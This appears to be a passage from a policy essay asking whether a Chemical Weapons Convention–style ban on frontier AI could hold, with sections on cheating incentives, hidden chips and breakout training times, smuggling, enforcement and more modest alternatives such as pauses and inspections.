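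2. It has held because of certain conditions, such as the low value of gas against protected troops and the stigma against using it.
3. Frontier AI meets enough of these conditions.
4. A similar ban could therefore work for frontier AI.

The chemical weapons ban has held only by a forgiving standard. No member is known to have rebuilt a large arsenal, but Assad's forces gassed Syrian towns, and nerve agent poisonings killed people in Malaysia and Britain. The convention survived because a few chemical bombs or a vial of nerve agent do not change the balance of power. MIRI fears that a single superintelligent system could kill everyone. If it is right, an AI ban violated as often as the chemical one would have failed. People who worry mainly about misuse could accept more violations.

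The explanation for the ban's success is reasonable, but it rests on one case. Nobody knows whether the ban would have held without the stigma, or if gas had been more useful, so nobody knows how many of these conditions a ban needs. An AI ban might also hold because a government that doubted it could control superintelligence would have little reason to build it in secret. That reason never applied to chemical weapons, which could not take over the country that made them.

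Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether frontier AI meets the conditions.

### What a government could gain by cheating

An army that uses gas on soldiers with masks gains very little. Frontier AI could speed up weapons research, cyberattacks and the whole economy, and rivals have no comparable defence. Scher and colleagues think a superintelligence might give whoever controlled it unrivalled economic, military and technological power. India had nuclear weapons to fall back on when it gave up chemical ones, but the most capable AI has no obvious substitute.

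*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives illustrative numbers for a country's choice between pausing AI development and secretly continuing it. The table shows how much each option is worth to that country, depending on what its rival does.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Advance | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Each country does better by advancing, whatever its rival does. Without monitoring, both would advance and get a payoff of 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 from a joint pause.

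Monitoring can deter cheating without catching every violation. If another country discovers the violation in time, it restarts its own programme and the cheat gets only 1.0. Cheating then stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32%, because its expected payoff is 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, the same as for complying. But a government that cheated anyway would still have a 68% chance of success, which would not satisfy anyone who fears extinction.

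The numbers depend on what governments believe. Gan values strategic control four times as much as survival without it, and admits that no evidence supports these values. The example also gives a lone cheat a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If governments put that chance above 34%, secret development would be worth less than 2.5, and a country that trusted its rival to pause would want to pause too. A shared belief in the danger could therefore reduce the incentive to break an AI ban, as low military value did for gas. But one government that thought the risk was low would be enough to restart the race.

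### An illustrative breakout

Suppose a government secretly collects AI chips and begins a forbidden training run of 10^27 operations. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, and the run makes use of 40% of that capacity. The time it needs is:

seconds = 10^27 / (number of chips × 10^15 × 0.4)

The run would take about 7.9 years with 10,000 chips and about 289 days with 100,000. If better methods cut the necessary compute to a third, the run with 100,000 chips would take about 96 days.

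Nobody would begin a 7.9-year training run, because a rival who waited for better chips and methods could start later and finish first. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, uses this trade-off to estimate the longest run worth starting. The smaller cluster is harmless in this example, but more realistic inputs change the result.

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. A run of 10^27 would be about twice that size. Epoch AI also finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. But someone violating the ban would not need to exceed the largest known run, because most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations.

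| Size of run | Reason for choosing it | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | The original example | 7.9 years | 289 days |
| 5 × 10^26 | Largest known run | 4 years | 145 days |
| 10^26 | More than most 2026 Claude models used | 289 days | 29 days |
| 10^24 | Limit in the MIRI draft | 3 days | 7 hours |

A training run of 289 days would span three of the MIRI draft's 90-day register updates, giving inspectors three chances to notice missing chips. A run of 29 days could start and finish between two updates, so inspectors would need continuous monitoring. They would be very unlikely to interrupt a three-day run, so they would have to find the chips before it began.

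Faster chips also shorten these times. The MIRI draft's estimate for a cluster of 16 H100s implies about 2.5 times the useful speed assumed here, partly because chips calculate faster with less precise numbers. At that speed, 100,000 chips would finish the run of 10^27 operations in about 116 days.

Better methods could matter even more, but estimates of their progress differ widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, lists three estimates that the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of roughly three or four each year. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of about ten, with an 80% range from two to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher figure for matching what an earlier model could do. The next table shows how long a run equivalent to today's 10^27 would take after one year of progress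 at each rate.

| Yearly improvement | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.6 years | 96 days |
| 10 times | 289 days | 29 days |
| 60 times | 48 days | 5 days |

At the two higher rates, inspectors would soon have to look for clusters of 10,000 chips as urgently as they would now look for clusters of 100,000. But a ban might slow this progress. The Epoch AI newsletter reports evidence that some improvements help mainly in very large training runs, which a ban would stop. It also suggests that much of the progress comes from better data, including text written by stronger models. Someone violating the ban could get such text from models that are already public.

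The calculation covers only the final training run. A real project would also need researchers, data and many smaller experiments, all of which take time and might reveal the project. But a spy who copied the weights of a finished model would not need a training run, and the first warning might come when someone used the model.

### How many chips a government could hide

Smuggling into China shows that large numbers of chips can go untracked. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, which would be about a third of China's total compute. The unit converts other chips into H100s by comparing their peak speeds, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cautions that it ignores differences in memory and software. An earlier estimate by the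 Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, covered only 2024 and had a median of 140,000 chips, though CNAS thought the true number might be as low as 10,000.

If one government controlled all 660,000 and connected them, it could finish the 10^27 run in about 44 days. They are probably spread among many buyers, and most are likely busy with ordinary work. A tenth of them could still finish the run in about 14 months.

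Trade records help investigators somewhat. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Such a mismatch, also common in the OPCW's trade declarations, may show that something is wrong, but not which building the servers are in.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the US Senate on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers with the company's chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Nvidia is investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, but Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China. Some attempts to inspect shipments were refused, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*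 (2026).

Chip smuggling into China is weaker evidence against a treaty than it seems. The smugglers are evading an American export rule that China never accepted, whereas a treaty would require China to look for the chips itself. But if the Chinese government wanted to cheat, it would start with a large stock of chips that foreigners have not located, and the United States would know that this stock existed.

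The supply of new chips is easier to control because few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that inspectors could track each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed. A secret factory for frontier chips is not feasible today because it would have to be so large and complex. Chemical inspectors have a harder task because thousands of ordinary plants could make dangerous chemicals.

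Existing chips are a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten start from a count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

Large clusters are easy to spot because they need a lot of power and cooling. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. From above, a site with 1,000 chips can look like a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

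Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a government trying to hide chips might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 of them. They acknowledge that their detection limit comes from a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. But that range includes clusters that could train a model with 10^26 operations within one to ten months. The government could also spread 100,000 chips across 100 buildings, though slow connections between them would make training harder.

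### Breaking out in the open

A government with large declared data centres could withdraw from the treaty, send the inspectors home and start training openly. Epoch AI lists a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, with the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, which could finish a training run of 10^27 operations in about 41 days.

Larger data centers are coming. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be capable of more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. Training GPT-4 took more than 10^25 operations, so that site could reach 10^27 in less than two weeks. The chemical convention requires 90 days' notice of withdrawal, but a similar clause in an AI ban would help only if the withdrawing government left its chips idle until the notice expired.

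If the chips stay in place, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, a data centre might switch from running a model for customers to training a new one within a day. Destroying the chips and their supply chain would give other countries far more warning. Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild.

This arrangement would also favour the United States. According to Epoch AI's *Publications* page for November 2026, Huawei's data centre at Horinger, one of China's largest, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. A run that took Colossus 2 one month would take Horinger about 14 months. China might therefore insist on deeper cuts to declared American computing power, or hide some chips as insurance.

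### Who else could build it

Judged only by the number of capable countries, a ban on frontier AI would be easier to maintain than the ban on chemical weapons, because a few parties can watch one another more closely than the convention's 193 can. Most industrial countries could make chemical weapons, while the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else in AI. Epoch AI finds that five American companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

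But compute is spread more widely among users than among owners. According to Epoch AI, the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A government that wanted a frontier programme could take over capacity that now serves other businesses. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next competitor might need a couple of years.

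Published weights spread the technology even faster. Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026. The gap may be larger in practice, because developers can tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones.

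If a ban began only after a dangerous ability had appeared, it might therefore be only months before people all over the world could download a model with that ability. Governments would have to act before then, on a forecast of danger, whereas the chemical negotiators had photographs of people killed by chemical weapons.

### Stigma and the companies' interests

Frontier AI has no history like the one that produced the stigma against gas, and millions of people like using it. Wasil points out that governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) only after they agreed on the danger, which the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made obvious. Experts still disagree about whether and when AI might cause a catastrophe.

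Opinion could change quickly, though. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A serious accident might turn such concern into a stigma, but this would help only if governments still had time to act. People would also have to distinguish superintelligence from the popular assistants that companies build with the same methods.

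The Chemical Weapons Convention barely affected manufacturers' ordinary business, but a ban on frontier AI would stop AI companies from improving their main product. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and investors expect better models in return.

Companies might still prefer a common limit to a race they consider dangerous, because a rule that bound every competitor would remove the fear of falling behind. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they are open to such a limit. But a company that would accept a limit for a year might not accept one that could last decades, like the one in the MIRI draft, and chipmakers would lose sales under either.

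### Who would punish a violation

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) looks for lessons for AI in five security agreements: the Chemical Weapons Convention, the IAEA's nuclear inspections, the American and Russian START treaties on nuclear arms, the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which governments coordinate export controls.

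Wasil and colleagues consider verification essential, and their best evidence is the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a secret weapons programme, Biopreparat, from 1973 to 1991. The programme employed more than 50,000 people, yet other governments learned its true size only from defectors. They also credit the OPCW's challenge inspections with a crucial role, which is hard to accept because no member is known to have requested one.

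Their other lessons concern what governments will agree to:

- Leading powers usually want extra influence. A rule of consensus protects them but can paralyse the agreement, as when Russia blocked updates to Wassenaar's control lists.
- Inspections have to protect secrets. The United States rejected inspections for the biological treaty in 2001, partly because of concern about companies' proprietary information.
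- Rules have to keep up with technology. The latest START treaty struggled with hypersonic weapons, and AI changes much faster than missiles do.
- Benefits encourage countries to join. The IAEA and the OPCW help members with peaceful uses, and an AI body could share safe applications.

Enforcement is the weakest point in all of these agreements. Inspectors can report a violation, but powerful governments decide what happens next. Sanctions helped bring Iran to a nuclear deal in 2015. The United States left the deal in 2018, although inspectors had found Iran in compliance, and Iran then began to exceed the limits. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the last START treaty because of Western support for Ukraine. An AI treaty between the United States and China could similarly collapse over an unrelated dispute, such as Taiwan, even if neither side had trained a forbidden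 model.

The five agreements that Wasil and colleagues studied cannot show how likely an AI treaty is to succeed, because the sample leaves out failed negotiations. None of the five required the leading powers to stop developing a technology they expected to transform their economies.

Libya and Syria disarmed largely because stronger countries threatened them. The United States and China could put similar pressure on almost any third country, and if they agreed on a ban, neither would veto sanctions the other proposed, as Russia did to protect Assad. But no one could put that kind of pressure on either of them.

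If two great powers banned frontier AI, each would have to deter the other from breaking the ban by threatening to resume its own programme, as in the pause in Gan's model. The Chemical Weapons Convention rejects this approach. Such a ban would be closer to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bound each side only as long as the other complied.

### Three weaker uses of the chemical model

A permanent ban on frontier AI would have to overcome all these problems at once. Governments could instead use parts of the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model for a more modest agreement.

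| Agreement | What it needs most | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Enough warning time until the pause ends, and a rival ready to restart | Lasting stigma, a permanent halt to the industry |
| Ban on narrow uses | A clear purpose to forbid, little demand for it, and a way to identify violators | A search for every hidden chip |
| Declarations and inspections without a ban | Cooperation from chip owners, and protection for their secrets | Strong penalties, agreement on how dangerous AI is |

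Wasil thinks an agreement should pause the development of advanced AI temporarily, to allow time for research on controlling it. A government can more easily accept a restriction that will end, and it gains less from cheating if everyone may soon resume development. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough to solve the problem.

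Gan's model shows why even a short pause could become unstable. The country in second place starts six months behind, and would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated while the leader stood still. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a country that began cheating after one year would need only 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. The leader has less and less time to notice and respond, so the two countries have to pay for more monitoring. After about 19 months in the example, monitoring costs more than the pause is worth.

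Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this to about 32 months, while doubling it would rule out the pause from the start. If the second country had as many chips as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months from the beginning, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. All of these dates depend on Gan's assumed payoffs and on treating a temporary lead as decisive, although in the same model the original leader still reaches the most advanced level first.

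Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Epoch AI reports that new capacity is doubling every nine months, so a pause could last somewhat longer. A treaty that also stopped the production of new chips would stop this growth, but it would be much harder to negotiate. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a pause from 2035 to 2040, which is far longer than the example supports without cheaper monitoring or limits on chips.

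**A ban on narrow uses** would forbid anyone to train or sell a model for making chemical or biological weapons. This is the closest match to the convention's general purpose criterion. Few armies want such a model, the public is already disgusted by these weapons, and companies would lose hardly any business.

Inspectors could not find every violation in advance, so the ban would depend on tracing attacks and prosecuting the people responsible. It would also have to deal with general models that can help with a forbidden task even though nobody built them for it. Companies can add safeguards, but users have often found ways around them. Because the ban would judge systems by their intended purpose, it would also miss an accidental loss of control.

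A narrow ban on cyberattack tools and autonomous weapons would be much less likely to hold, because armies value them and they fall into Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone".

Without a ban, governments could still register their chips, report large training runs and admit inspectors. Companies would have less reason to cheat, because they could build almost anything they wanted openly and legally. Some governments would still conceal military projects.

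*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recommends starting with an incomplete system that governments can strengthen quickly if they later want strict rules. The best nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. IAEA inspections began with research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest systems, but an earlier system that focused on declared sites repeatedly missed secret ones.

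The inspections matter as much as the declarations. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have had to submit yearly reports on their laboratories since 1987, but no inspector checks them, and Biopreparat, the secret Soviet bioweapons program, continued for four years after the reports began.

Such a system would give governments a count of the chips and some practice in inspecting data centres, which would be useful if they later agreed on a pause, but it would not stop anyone from training a dangerous model. Governments would benefit from starting early, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, and each year of delay adds more chips than the last to the number that inspectors would have to find.
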